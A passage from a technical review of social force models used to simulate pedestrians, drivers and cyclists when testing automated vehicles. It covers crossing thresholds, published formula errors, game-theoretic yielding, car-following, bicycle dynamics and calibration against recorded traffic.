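Yang and colleagues ran the model against three speed controllers. The first held the car's starting speed and ignored the pedestrian. The second braked whenever it predicted that the pedestrian would enter the lane, just hard enough to stop 3 m short. A car travelling at 10 m/s, 21.5 m from the pedestrian, would need a steady deceleration of 2.7 m/s². The third used model predictive control. At each step, it searched 15 steps ahead for the plan that stayed close to the desired speed, used little throttle or brake and kept the car 3 m away from the pedestrian. If it found no such plan, it braked as hard as it could. The second and third controllers both predicted the pedestrian's path by assuming constant velocity. The simulation gave the car and the pedestrian each other's exact positions and speeds.

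The car started at one of six distances from the crossing point, between 11.5 and 36.5 m, and at one of five speeds, between 2 and 10 m/s. These 30 combinations gave initial TTAs from 1.15 to 18.25 s. Each combination was run 200 times with each of three controllers, for a total of 18,000 runs. Only the pedestrian's threshold and desired speed varied between repetitions.

When the threshold was longer than the initial TTA, the pedestrian usually let the car pass. The smallest distance between them was then about the same in every run, because the pedestrian stood at the roadside and the car stayed in its lane. When the pedestrian went first, the braking controller generally kept the largest distance but gave a rougher ride than the predictive controller. The braking controller had a higher average speed than the predictive one at high speeds and a lower one at low speeds. With the controller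 that ignored the pedestrian, the car hit them in some runs at the higher speeds.

The team plotted these results for the starting distance of 21.5 m, which accounts for 3,000 of the runs, and reported that the other distances followed a similar pattern. They did not publish the number of collisions for any controller or the share of pedestrians who crossed first. The model can produce encounters in which the car yields and encounters in which the pedestrian yields. The experiment cannot show whether real people would yield as often, because the team set the parameters by hand from earlier publications and did not compare the runs with recorded crossings.

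### Two details to check before reusing the model

The first is the sign of the goal force. The article prints it as

goal force = 300 · (current velocity − desired velocity)

With this formula, a pedestrian who is standing still and wants to walk forward accelerates backwards. The force grows as they speed up, and they reach the speed limit of 2.5 m/s after half a second. The formula should subtract the current velocity from the desired velocity, as Helbing and Molnár's equation does. The same reversed sign appears in the 2018 model, in the crowd model and in a 2022 model by Crosato and colleagues. Since the simulated pedestrians in these articles walk towards their destinations, the programs presumably use the correct sign or a negative gain.

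The crowd model has a second reversal of this kind. Yang and colleagues describe multiplying the goal force by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as the push from the car grows. As printed, the factor is 0 when there is no car nearby, so the pedestrian would never set off.

The gap threshold is a harder problem because the right value is not obvious. The multi-state model draws it from a normal distribution with a mean of 2.5 s and a listed spread of 4.0 s. If 4.0 s is the standard deviation, about 27% of the thresholds are negative. A pedestrian with a negative threshold accepts any gap, and so walks out even when a car is one metre away.

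The number may be a variance, in which case the standard deviation would be 2 s and about 11% of thresholds would be negative. But the table lists the spread in seconds, and a variance would be in seconds squared. The program may instead discard negative values and draw again, though the article mentions no such step. Yang (2020) released the program in *Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction (VPI) in Crossing Scenarios* with instructions for choosing the controller and the car's starting state. The instructions don't cover how it draws thresholds, so an engineer who reuses the program should check that part of the code first.

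The choice affects the test. Take a car with a TTA of 3.0 s:

| How the program treats the listed spread of 4.0 | Pedestrians who would accept a 3.0 s gap |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation, negative thresholds kept | 55% |
| Standard deviation, negative thresholds redrawn | 39% |
| Variance, negative thresholds kept | 60% |
| Variance, negative thresholds redrawn | 55% |

Redrawing also raises the average threshold, from 2.5 s to 4.3 s if the listed spread is a standard deviation.

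Some pedestrians would still cross dangerously if the negative values were removed. A pedestrian in the middle of the waiting area has to walk 3.7 m to clear the lane, which takes about 1.5 s even at the maximum speed of 2.5 m/s. With the listed values, 40% of thresholds are shorter than that, so pedestrians with those thresholds would accept gaps too short to clear the lane unless the car slows down. A vehicle test may need some reckless pedestrians, but the engineer should add them on purpose and know how many there are, so that the danger of the test doesn't depend on a setting in the random number generator.

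### Getting round a stopped car

A threshold determines when the pedestrian starts to cross, but it does not prevent deadlock when a car has stopped between the pedestrian and their destination. The force pulling the pedestrian toward the destination and the repulsive force from the car can then cancel, leaving the pedestrian stuck.

A model from 2021 uses temporary destinations, or sub-goals, to combine the influence of a car with that of other pedestrians. Its developers meant it for many kinds of encounter, including ones where several people react to each other and to a vehicle at once. But in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022) found that the pedestrian in this model got stuck beside a stationary car, on the opposite side from the destination. In the same situation, the pedestrian in their own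 model walked around the car.

The model splits the car's influence on a pedestrian into three forces. The first pushes the pedestrian away from the car's body. The second guides them around the car, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on which way is shorter, and fades as they approach their destination. Because it points along the car's side, it keeps the pedestrian moving when the first force and the pull toward the destination cancel out. The third pushes the pedestrian sideways out of the area in front of a moving car.

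The weights of the two forces depend on the car's speed *v*. The force that leads people around the car has a weight of 1 / (1 + 0.1*v*²), and the sideways force has the remaining weight. When the car is stationary, only the first force acts. The two have equal weight at 3.2 m/s, and the sideways force has 91% of the weight at 10 m/s. The sideways force also reaches farther at higher speeds. A 75 kg pedestrian ten metres ahead of a car moving at 10 m/s, near the middle of its path, feels a sideways push of about 1.8 m/s². In the multi-state model, the push at that distance is practically zero.

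Crosato and colleagues also replaced the yes-or-no threshold with a number between 0 and 1, which they call motivation. The program first works out the pedestrian's time advantage: the car's TTA minus the time needed to cross and a reaction time of 0.05 s. It then computes a target value:

target = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3 · time advantage − 0.3 · car's acceleration − 2.2)))

At each time step, the motivation moves a fifth of the way towards the target. The goal force is proportional to the motivation and acts only while the motivation is above 0.3.

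For a car at constant speed, the target exceeds 0.3 when the time advantage is more than 0.45 s. A pedestrian crossing one 3 m lane at the model's preferred speed of 2.0 m/s therefore needs a TTA of at least 2.0 s, and one crossing both lanes needs 3.5 s. Braking affects the target directly, before it has changed the TTA much. The pedestrian responds to a car that slows down at 2 m/s² as if it were 0.2 s further away. The multi-state pedestrian responds to braking only through the change in TTA.

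The printed pseudocode leaves out the 2.2, and without it the pedestrian would set off even when the car was due to arrive 0.28 s too early. The goal force also drops to zero when the motivation falls below 0.3. Since the goal force is what slows pedestrians down, one who lost confidence halfway across would keep going at the same speed unless the force from the car changed it. Making the pedestrian hesitate requires an added braking term.

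The team compared the model's crossing decisions with two experiments on people, one of them in virtual reality, and found that its curve of crossing probability followed both sets of data well. They judged the fit from a plot and gave no error figure. Their comparison of walking paths with the sub-goal model was also visual. They measured computing time, which matters when a program has to simulate millions of steps. Each acceleration took 0.36 ms to compute, against 60 ms for the sub-goal model.

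They needed the speed because they used the pedestrian to train a car's driving software by trial and error. The software's reward combined the car's progress with the pedestrian's, in proportions that the team could set. When the car trained with this pedestrian from the start, it drove aggressively even at settings meant to make it considerate. The pedestrian was so cautious that the car learned to favor its own progress and hardly explored braking. To correct this, the team replaced the pedestrian for the first half of the training with a reckless one who always crossed. Cars trained this way at considerate settings slowed down early to let the pedestrian cross, while a car rewarded only for its own progress accelerated to prevent the pedestrian from crossing. A test that counts only collisions can therefore miss aggressive driving if the simulated pedestrian always gives way.

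### Walking towards the back of the car

In the models described so far, a car either repels pedestrians or is an obstacle they walk around. *Study on Collision Avoidance Behavior in the Social Force-Based Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Simulation* (Wang, Liu and Liu, 2025) found, in video recordings of unsignalised crossings, that pedestrians who had rejected the gap in front of a car tended to drift towards its rear, which let them start crossing as soon as it had passed. A purely repulsive force cannot reproduce this drift because it always points away from the car.

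In their model, the pedestrian first compares the gap in the traffic with the time needed to cross, including a reaction time of 0.7 to 1.0 s. For the first car in a stream, the gap is its TTA. For each later car, it is the time that car needs to cover the distance to the car in front.

The model then applies separate forces across and along the road. Across the road, the car pushes the pedestrian back with a force that fades exponentially. This force acts within a distance of the car's rear equal to 7 m plus 1.5 m for every m/s of the car's speed, or 22 m at 10 m/s. Along the road, a second force draws the pedestrian towards the car's rear, weakening steadily with distance and reaching zero at 7 m. It acts only if the gap behind the car is long enough to cross in, because a pedestrian who would also have to wait for the next car has no reason to move towards the rear of this one.

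To test the model, the team recreated one scene from the DUT dataset, a collection of filmed encounters between pedestrians and vehicles. They tracked the four pedestrians who were in direct conflict with a vehicle and compared their average speeds with those in two simulations, one using the new model and the other using an earlier force model in which repulsion depends mainly on distance.

| Pedestrian | Speed error, earlier model | Speed error, new model |
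|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.87% | 13.39% |
| 2 | 7.59% | 1.01% |
| 3 | 6.45% | 3.59% |
| 4 | 2.36% | 5.00% |

The gain is large for the first pedestrian, whose conflict was in front of a vehicle, but the fourth pedestrian's average speed got worse. Four people in one scene are too few to estimate how well the model does in general. The test was also not independent, since Wang, Liu and Liu had used the same dataset to choose the parameters. They do have good evidence for the behaviour itself, which they saw in real footage. The earlier model did not reproduce it, and instead had some pedestrians try to pass in front of the car and then wait for it to slow down.

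With 20 vehicles and 20 pedestrians, a step took 0.02 s on a desktop computer, fast enough for real-time simulation.

### Weighting the forces by risk

Another repair keeps the original forces but changes their weights. *Free Energy-Inspired Cognitive Risk Integration for AV Navigation in Pedestrian-Rich Environments* (Dang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the objection that a car that has just driven past should not push as hard as one approaching from the same distance.

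The program calculates a virtual distance to each neighbour, meaning any nearby car or person. This distance is shorter than the real one if the neighbour is approaching and longer if it is moving away, and the difference grows with the neighbour's speed and acceleration. A short virtual distance means a high physical risk. The program also measures surprise, which is the mismatch between how fast the simulated pedestrian predicts a neighbour will move and what the neighbour does. The larger the mismatch, the more the physical risk counts. The combined risk is the weight of the repulsive force from that neighbour. As the highest of these weights goes up, the weight of the goal force goes down, so a pedestrian at high risk puts off getting to the destination.

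The team took 78 scenes from recordings of a shared street at Hamburg-Bergedorf station, each with one vehicle and three pedestrians. They fitted four pedestrian models to 77% of the scenes and tested them on the rest:

| Model | Average position error | Final position error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.53 m | 2.87 m | 9.3% |
| Social force, fixed weights | 0.83 m | 0.62 m | 3.7% |
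| Weighted by physical risk | 0.81 m | 0.52 m | 3.7% |
| Weighted by physical risk and surprise | 0.78 m | 0.44 m | 0% |

The full model reduced the average error by 6% and the final error by 28%. The fall in collisions is less impressive than it looks, because the test set has only 18 scenes with 54 pedestrians. The percentages match 5, 2, 2 and 0 collisions. The fixed-weight model had two collisions and the full model had none, but if each collision were equally likely to occur with either model, the fixed-weight model would have both about one time in four. Some of the collisions may not have involved the car, because Dang and colleagues also counted collisions between pedestrians.

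The simulation advanced in steps of 0.5 s, and a pedestrian at the model's top speed walks a metre in each step. Steps that long can hide collisions or cause them, so part of the difference may come from the time step rather than the model.

Weighting by physical risk alone, which was the answer to the original objection, did not change the collision rate. In one published example, the pedestrians with fixed weights and with physical risk alone both kept walking straight and collided, while the pedestrian in the full model took a detour and returned to its path once the neighbour had gone. These results suggest that surprise adds something useful, but 18 scenes are far too few to be sure.

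The team also used this pedestrian model to train a car's driving software. The car reached its destination without a collision in 17 of 18 test scenes (94%), compared with 83% for an earlier method. Training and testing used the same pedestrian model, so the result is weak evidence of how the car would cope with people who behave differently.

### When a force is enough

In a car park or a shared square, where cars move at walking pace and nobody has to wait for a turn, a vehicle force can be enough without an explicit decision to cross. The force should reach further ahead of a faster car, as in the crowd model, and the engineer should keep cars below the 4 m/s for which that model was made. If a car may stop in a pedestrian's way, the pedestrian also needs a force that leads them around it. People who walk in groups need further rules, such as those in *An Agent-Based Model to Predict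 Pedestrians Trajectories with an Autonomous Vehicle* (Prédhumeau, Mancheva et al., 2021).

A pedestrian at a kerb beside traffic moving at street speed needs a decision rule. For a single car, a threshold on the TTA is a reasonable start. The program has to check it at every time step, because a pedestrian who decides only once will not respond if the AV brakes afterwards. If the test is about how clearly the AV signals that it will yield, the model of Crosato and colleagues is the better choice, since its pedestrian responds directly to braking. In a stream of cars, the rule should include the gap behind each car as well as the one in front, and the drift towards the rear becomes worth adding.

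Some models use game theory to represent yielding when two road users each wait to see what the other does, which neither a force nor a threshold represents. Whichever rule makes the decision, forces are still useful afterward because they turn a decision to go into a path and a speed that the AV's sensors can track.

Three short trials will expose most mistakes in a crossing model before any AV is involved. In the first, a car drives past at a constant 10 m/s, with a TTA well below the pedestrian's threshold, and the pedestrian should stay still at the kerb. In the second, the car stops several metres short of the crossing point, and the pedestrian should cross. In the third, the car is parked between the pedestrian and the destination, and the pedestrian should walk round it without touching it.

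## Modelling drivers and cyclists with forces

A test on an ordinary street also needs other cars and bicycles. Like pedestrians, drivers and cyclists want to reach a destination and keep their distance from others, so a modeller can give them similar forces. But a vehicle cannot move directly sideways, it usually keeps to a lane, and its driver has to react to things much further ahead. The average pedestrian in the 1995 model can stop within 0.67 m, while a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 39 m at a comfortable braking rate of 2.5 m/s².

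### From a force to a steering angle

In a pedestrian model, a sideways force moves the walker sideways. The same equation would make a parked car slide across the road. To prevent this, the program can split the summed force in two. The part along the vehicle's heading sets the acceleration or braking, and the part across the heading sets the steering angle:

tan(steering angle) = wheelbase · sideways acceleration / speed²

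For a car with a wheelbase of 2.92 m to follow a sideways force of 1 m/s², its front wheels have to turn by 1.7° at 10 m/s. At 2 m/s they have to turn by 36°, which is about as far as they go on most cars, and at 1 m/s by 71°, which is impossible. If the program limits the angle to 35°, the car at 1 m/s accelerates sideways at only 0.24 m/s², and the rest of the force has no effect.

Grigoropoulos et al. (2019), in *Introducing the effect of bicyclist stabilization control in microscopic traffic simulation*, report that traffic modellers have added vehicle dynamics mainly for this purpose. An early example is a 2012 model by Huang and Fellendorf. According to Yoon and Ayalew (2018), in *Social Force Control for Human-Like Autonomous Driving*, a feedback controller in that model computed the steering angle from the force, and separate rules set the acceleration.

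### What pulls and pushes a driver

*Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of models of how drivers interact, describes a goal force, repulsive forces and attractive forces. The goal force works as it does for pedestrians. The desired speed can be the speed limit or can fall as the driver approaches a junction. Other vehicles, road edges and stop signs repel the driver. Attraction explains why some drivers stay close behind the vehicle ahead, for example to share its right of way or to stop others from cutting in. One intersection model in the review also has a force for gaps that a car can pass through.

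Models of drivers also need a force that keeps the car in its lane. In Li and Liu (2024), *A Modified Social Force Model for Lane-Disciplined Vehicular Traffic Simulation*, this force grows with the square of the car's distance from the lane's centre line. In *Force-based Heterogeneous Traffic Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, by Chao, Jin and colleagues, both edges of the lane repel the car, and the two forces cancel in the middle.

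Such a force would keep a car in its lane permanently, so Chao and colleagues add a rule for changing lanes. The program calculates how much acceleration the driver would gain from the change, then adds 0.4 times the combined change in acceleration for the drivers behind in the old and new lanes. If the total exceeds 0.5 m/s², the new lane attracts the car strongly enough to overcome the lane force. A driver who would gain 1.0 m/s² but make the driver behind in the new lane lose 1.5 m/s² doesn't change lanes, because the total is 1.0 − 0.4 · 1.5 = 0.4 m/s².

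### Car-following as a force along a line

Traffic engineers had models of drivers long before social force models existed. A car-following model computes a driver's acceleration from the speed of the car ahead and the gap to it. It is a one-dimensional force model in which the goal force pulls the car forward and the car ahead pushes it back.

Chao and colleagues take their repulsion from the leader almost unchanged from a widely used car-following model, the intelligent driver model:

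braking = *b* · (*s*\* / *s*)², with *s*\* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

Here *s* is the gap between the bumpers and *s*\* is the gap the driver wants. The wanted gap consists of a minimum distance *s*₀, the distance the car covers in a safety time *T*, and an extra distance if the car is catching up with its leader at a relative speed Δ*v*. The driver's maximum acceleration is *a* and the comfortable braking rate is *b*. (The original model multiplies the bracket by *a* instead of *b*.)

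Suppose a car at 5 m/s is 10 m behind one at 3 m/s. With *a* and *b* both 2.5 m/s², a minimum distance of 2 m and a safety time of 0.5 s, the driver wants a gap of 2 + 2.5 + 2 = 6.5 m. The repulsive force from the car ahead is 2.5 · (6.5 / 10)² = 1.06 m/s². If the driver's desired speed is 6 m/s and the relaxation time is 2.4 s, the goal force is (6 − 5) / 2.4 = 0.42 m/s², so the car slows down at 0.64 m/s². The goal force has the same form as Helbing and Molnár's, but they use a relaxation time of 0.5 s.

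Researchers have also extended car-following models to two dimensions. *The intelligent agent model* (Treiber and Chaudhari, 2023) keeps the basic idea of the social force model but derives the forces from car-following equations, so one model covers cars in lanes, traffic without lanes, bicycles and pedestrians. The one-dimensional version is enough for a road where everyone stays in lane.

### Forces and a game in a shared space

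In a shared space, cars and pedestrians use the same surface with equal priority, so a driver cannot rely on lanes or right of way. Johora and Müller's model of such spaces, presented in *Modeling Interactions of Multimodal Road Users in Shared Spaces*, has three layers.

The top layer plans a path for each road user, ignoring the others. The program connects the corners of buildings and other obstacles wherever one corner is visible from another, and searches this network for a route. It then moves the route's turning points away from the corners, because people keep some distance from walls.

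The middle layer moves everyone along these paths with forces. All other road users repel a pedestrian, but only other cars repel a car. For simple encounters, cars have three extra rules:

| Rule | When it applies | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | A pedestrian within 15° of the car's heading is very close or has already started to cross | Slows down to let the pedestrian pass |
| Following | A car within 10° of the heading is travelling in almost the same direction | Follows it, or halves its own speed if the gap is too small |
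| Courtesy | A road user within 20° of the heading is crossing at roughly a right angle | Halves its speed and eventually stops |

While a car is following or giving way, the program switches off the usual repulsion between cars.

Halving a car's speed in one time step is a risky way to model braking, because the braking rate then depends on the length of the step. A car at 4 m/s that halves its speed in a half-second step brakes at 4 m/s². With a step of a tenth of a second, the same rule gives 20 m/s², which no ordinary car can achieve.

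The third layer is for conflicts that these rules do not settle. It treats them as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to an action and the others respond. The driver moves first and can continue or slow down. The pedestrian can continue, slow down or walk behind the car. The basic payoffs are as follows, with the driver's first:

| | Pedestrian continues | Pedestrian slows down | Pedestrian walks behind the car |
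|---|---|---|---|
| Driver continues | −100, −100 | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Driver slows down | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The program first finds the pedestrian's best response to each of the driver's actions. If the driver continues, the pedestrian does best to walk behind the car, and the driver gets 2. If the driver slows down, the pedestrian does best to continue, and the driver gets 0. The driver therefore continues. The middle layer then carries out both decisions.

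With these payoffs the car would always go first, so the program adjusts them based on whether the other road user is moving slowly, how many conflicts there are, how often the driver has already given way, whether the pedestrian belongs to a group, and whether the car has another car in front or behind. In one of the recorded encounters, the adjustments gave the driver 2 points for slowing down and none for continuing, and the simulated car gave way, as the real one had.

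Johora and Müller did not publish the sizes of the adjustments, because they had too few recorded encounters to determine them reliably. An engineer therefore cannot rebuild the game from the article alone.

Researchers simulated 117 conflicts recorded in a shared space in Hamburg. The simulated paths were close to the real ones, but the speeds were not. On average, simulated cars were 2.2 times as fast as the recorded cars, and simulated pedestrians were 1.7 times as fast. Simulated drivers also braked and accelerated more sharply than in the recordings, and everyone kept larger distances. These errors would matter in a vehicle test because a car travelling at more than twice the recorded speed reaches the crossing point in less than half the time, which changes the gap that the pedestrian has to judge.

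The team also ran one scene without the game. All the cars swerved instead of stopping, while some pedestrians stopped and others walked back and forth. This is only one scene, but it shows what can go wrong when a model uses forces alone to determine who goes first.

*Investigating the Role of Pedestrian Groups in Shared Spaces through Simulation Modeling* (Ahmed, Johora and Müller, 2022) extended the model to people who walk together. A group can follow one leader across the road or split, with some members crossing while the others wait for the car to pass. The paper also improved the driver model. A car now responds to one influence at a time: its goal force, the car ahead, the result of the game or the need to stop for a pedestrian. Both players lose 50 points if both slow down, which discourages them from waiting for each other. Braking now depends on distance as well as speed, and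 the car halves its speed only when it is very close.

### A driver who plans ahead

A driver often brakes or changes lanes well before another car is close enough to exert much force. Yoon and Ayalew represent this with model predictive control, the method used in one of the speed controllers that Yang and colleagues tested. Their program searches for the steering and acceleration that minimise the total social force over a short period ahead. It carries out the first part of the plan and then searches again.

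The total has three terms:

- The target force is the square of the difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, so driving slowly is costly.
- The object force comes from other vehicles up to 200 m away. It rises towards infinity as the gap shrinks to the braking distance, which is the distance the car covers in 2 or 3 seconds.
- The lane force grows as the car leaves the centre of its lane or points away from the direction of the road.

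The search also penalises hard steering, braking and acceleration. It considers only plans within the car's steering and acceleration limits and predicts the car's path with a model of its tyres and mass, so a plan can never require the car to move sideways. The car may not leave the road, but it may cross lane markings if that lowers the total.

In the first of three simulations, the car started at 17.9 m/s on a single-lane road, 150 m behind a vehicle travelling at 3.6 m/s. It accelerated towards the speed limit of 20.1 m/s, then braked, and after about 20 s it was following at the slower vehicle's speed. In the second simulation, on a four-lane road, it changed lanes instead, because the brief rise in the lane force was a smaller penalty than staying behind. In the third, it overtook two groups of slow vehicles. The second lane change was later and more abrupt than the first because vehicles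 from the first group were still exerting repulsive forces on the car.

The same three terms produced both following and overtaking, without a separate rule for either. But the other vehicles all drove at constant speed and never reacted, and the program had their exact positions. Yoon and Ayalew call the model human-like, but they had not yet compared it with recorded driving.

Their formula also has a problem with cars that cut in. The object force is infinite at the braking distance but falls at shorter distances. At 17.9 m/s, the braking distance is at least 36 m. If another car pulls in 20 m ahead, the program can reduce the force by driving closer. None of the three simulations tested this, because every other vehicle started at least 150 m ahead.

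### Cars, bicycles and pedestrians in one simulation

Chao and colleagues' 2019 simulation tests AVs among several kinds of road user. One layer computes how cars, bicycles and pedestrians each behave around others of their own kind. A second layer adds the forces between cars and pedestrians and between cars and bicycles. The AV under test joins the simulated road users in a closed loop.

A driver's response to a bicycle depends on the bicycle's position. A bicycle alongside the car exerts a sideways force on it that decays exponentially. A bicycle in front or a crossing pedestrian makes the car brake. The braking formula is the same as for a leading car, but without the extra distance for catching up.

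Leaving the extra distance out of the wanted gap makes drivers brake late. In a numerical solution, a car with the values from the earlier example approaches a pedestrian standing in its lane. It brakes at only 0.3 m/s² when it is 10 m away, then at about 5 m/s² over the last two metres, and stops 1.4 m from the pedestrian. With the extra distance included, the car stops 2 m away and never brakes harder than 2 m/s². An engineer who reuses this simulation should put the missing term back.

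The pedestrian first compares the time needed to cross with the time until the car arrives. During the crossing, a force pushes the pedestrian away from the car, but in the published formula this force grows with distance. It is 0.8 m/s² at 2 m, 2.3 m/s² at 10 m and 11 m/s² at 100 m, so the program has to limit the force's range.

The simulation ran about 800 road users in real time on a laptop, at 30 frames per second. Chao and colleagues compared it with two driving simulators, Apollo and CARLA. In Apollo, a pedestrian on a fixed path walked into a stopped car. In their own simulation, the car and the pedestrian both slowed down, and the pedestrian crossed once the car had stopped. This is a clear improvement on a scripted path, but the team chose the parameters by judgement and did not compare the behaviour with recordings of real people. The simulated drivers' preferred speeds are only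 2 to 6 m/s (7 to 22 km/h), so simulating normal street traffic would require different values.

### Cyclists

Cyclists move more freely than drivers but less freely than pedestrians. They overtake within a lane, switch between road and pavement and cut across junctions, but they need room to turn and brake. *Simulating bicycle traffic by the Intelligent-Driver Model* (2018) applied a car-following equation to cyclists riding in single file. Such an equation can reproduce how cyclists speed up and slow down, but not how they swerve.

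*A movement and interaction model for cyclists and other non-lane-based road users* (Kaths, 2023) splits the social force into a change of speed and a change of direction. Only the most critical road user ahead affects the cyclist's speed, while everyone ahead within a certain radius can affect the direction. A cyclist following a line of riders therefore brakes no harder when the line is longer. A red light acts like a large obstacle along the stop line, except that cyclists slow down for it without steering around it.

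Kaths fitted the model to the paths of 634 cyclists at four junctions with traffic lights in Munich. The average desired speed was 5.2 m/s and the average relaxation time for speed was 3.8 s, more than seven times the value for pedestrians in the 1995 model. A cyclist starting from rest therefore accelerates at about 1.4 m/s². The model predicted changes of speed best with a reaction time of 1.2 s and changes of direction best with one of about 0.6 s. A cyclist at the desired speed covers 6.2 m in 1.2 s. Direction was harder to predict, partly because nobody knows exactly where each cyclist wanted to go. Even so, for more than half of the cyclists, the model did significantly better than assuming constant velocity.

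A cyclist also has to stay upright. To turn left, a rider first steers slightly right, which makes the bicycle lean left into the turn. Schmidt, Dabiri and colleagues (2024), in *Essential Bicycle Dynamics for Microscopic Traffic Simulation*, modelled this by treating the summed force as the rider's desired velocity. The simulated rider then steers and leans to reach that velocity.

When the team made this rider turn suddenly, the bicycle first swerved 23 cm in the opposite direction. In an encounter between three cyclists, one needed 48 cm more room to the side than when riding a bicycle that could not lean. The PET between two of the cyclists was 1.86 s with leaning and 1.64 s without. Half a metre can determine whether an AV overtakes a cyclist safely or hits them. However, the team set the parameters by hand, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The simulated bicycle also becomes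 unstable below about 2.3 m/s and cannot come to a controlled stop, so it cannot be used for a test at a red light.

For *Investigating mixed traffic dynamics of pedestrians and non-motorized vehicles at urban intersections*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) filmed a busy junction in Shenzhen with a drone. Pedestrians mostly kept to the zebra crossing and formed three main streams. Riders often left their lanes and crossed from one side of the zebra crossing to the other. Their median speed hardly fell when there were more pedestrians, from 3.49 m/s at the lowest density to 3.47 m/s at the highest. Their maximum speed fell much more, from 6.85 m/s to 4.40 m/s. Yu and colleagues conclude that riders give too little attention to safety. The speeds fit that explanation, but they do not measure how closely the riders passed pedestrians.

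In their model, the force depends on the time to collision, as in the model by Karamouzas and colleagues, and on the angle between the two directions of travel. If a rider and a pedestrian cross at a right angle, the force pushes them apart along the line between them. If they meet head-on, the force pushes them entirely sideways, which prevents the face-to-face deadlock of the older models.

After fitting, the simulated positions differed from the recorded ones by 0.154 m on average. Yu and colleagues describe this as 0.77% of the width of the 20 m area, but that width is a poor indicator of how hard the paths were to predict. They don't report the error of the original social force model or of constant velocity on the same paths, either of which would be a better comparison. The data come from one junction, and because the model contains no motor vehicles, it can simulate pedestrians and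 riders in an AV test but not their response to the AV.

### Four objections from 2025

Rahmani, Calvert and van Arem (2025) argue in *Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions* that social force models are poorly suited to vehicles because they do not represent drivers' decisions explicitly, do not handle turning limits well, are too complex for dense traffic and have too many parameters. In their model, a planner finds a path that the car can physically follow, and a controller then steers, accelerates and brakes along it while avoiding others.

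The objection about decisions applies to models that only add up forces. When Johora and Müller removed the game, nothing in the model determined who should go first, and the cars swerved. With the game, an engineer can look up which payoff made a driver yield. The lane-change rule of Chao and colleagues is just as easy to check. A lane change in Yoon and Ayalew's model is harder to explain because it results from a search over many possible plans.

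Social force models can include turning limits, but some do not. Yoon and Ayalew build the limits into the search, and Schmidt and colleagues limit how bicycles turn by modelling steering and leaning. The published equations of Johora and Müller and of Chao and colleagues contain no steering angle. Johora and Müller do not let drivers choose to swerve in the game, because cars cannot move sideways, but the forces can still push a car in any direction. Both models would need the conversion to a steering angle to give an AV's sensors realistic cars to track.

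The evidence on computing time goes against Rahmani and colleagues. Chao and colleagues simulated hundreds of road users in real time on a laptop, and the computing time grew roughly in proportion to their number. A search like Yoon and Ayalew's needs more computation for each driver, and they did not report how long it took. But a test at a crossing rarely needs more than a few cars.

The number of parameters is the most serious of the four problems. Johora and Müller's game has 12 adjustments to its payoffs, and the version for groups has 26. Chao and colleagues list 13 values for cars and bicycles alone. According to the 2022 review by Wang and colleagues, such values are hard to determine because most cannot be measured directly, one value often affects several kinds of behaviour, and one kind of behaviour often depends on several values. Kaths shows that a smaller model, with five parameters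 for speed and five for direction, can be fitted. For ordinary traffic in lanes, an engineer can avoid much of this work by using a car-following model with a lane-change rule. But Rahmani and colleagues warn that many lane-based models rule out collisions by design, so they cannot simulate the careless driver that a safety test may need.

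## Fitting the parameters to recorded traffic

Developers chose many of the parameters in the models above by judgement. To calibrate a model, an engineer adjusts its parameters until its output matches recordings of what real people did. This can have a large effect on a test. *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a 20% error in reproducing interactions led to an error of up to 135% in the safety evaluation.

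### The procedure

1. Choose recordings that show the situation in the planned test, at similar speeds.
2. Extract the trajectories. Software finds each person in every frame, links the positions into a path and converts pixels to metres. The paths then need smoothing. If each position is off by a random 5 cm and the camera takes 30 frames a second, a speed computed from two successive frames is off by about 2.1 m/s, which is more than walking speed. Heavy smoothing, however, also flattens sudden stops.
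3. Set some scenes aside before fitting anything. The split should be by scene and not by person, because people in the same scene react to each other. An engineer who wants to use the model elsewhere should hold out a whole location.
4. Choose an error measure.
5. Search for the parameters that make the error as small as possible in the fitting scenes, then compute the error in the held-out scenes.
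6. Check that the recordings determine each parameter, because very different values may fit equally well.

For the fourth step, most studies measure the distance between the simulated and recorded positions at each moment and average it over the path. Squaring the distances first gives large misses more weight. Neither measure distinguishes timing errors from position errors. At an average walking speed of 1.34 m/s, a simulated pedestrian who follows the recorded path one second late has the same error as one who keeps perfect time but walks 1.34 m to the side. If the pedestrian crosses ahead of a car, the delay shortens the PET by one second, while the sideways shift hardly changes it. Studies therefore also have to check behaviour, such as who goes first, even when the trajectory error is small.

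### One simulated pedestrian among recorded ones

Johansson, Helbing and Shukla (2007), in *Specification of a Microscopic Pedestrian Model by Evolutionary Adjustment*, developed a fitting method that later studies still use. They filmed pedestrians from above in Budapest and Stuttgart and tracked their heads. For each run, they picked one person and a starting moment, then used the social force model to simulate that person for a short time while everyone else followed their recorded paths. They set the simulated person's destination to the end of that person's recorded path, and the desired speed to the highest speed the real person had reached.

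After each run, the team divided the distance between the simulated pedestrian and the real one by the distance the real one had walked. They repeated this for every pedestrian and several starting moments, and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the best parameters. This kind of algorithm scores a population of parameter sets, keeps the best, combines and slightly alters them to produce new ones, and repeats.

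| What the repulsion depends on | Relative error |
|---|---|
| No repulsion, everyone keeps their velocity | 66% |
| Distance only | 60% |
| Distance and the other person's velocity (1995 version) | 59% |
| Distance and relative velocity | 39% |

In Johansson and colleagues' figures, including relative velocity cut the error by about a third, while distance alone was barely better than no repulsion at all. They nevertheless concluded that velocity does not improve the prediction much, and they used the distance-only version for large crowds because it is faster to compute.

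The fit also showed that people react mostly to what is in front of them. In the distance-only version, someone directly behind has 12% of the influence of someone directly ahead, compared with 50% in the 1995 simulations. The team then fitted the force at each distance separately, without assuming a formula, and the result still followed an exponential curve.

To exclude untypical or exceptional behaviour from the scoring, the team averaged only the middle 30% of the errors. That is sensible for planning a railway station, but the whole purpose of an AV test may be to see how the vehicle responds to an exceptional pedestrian.

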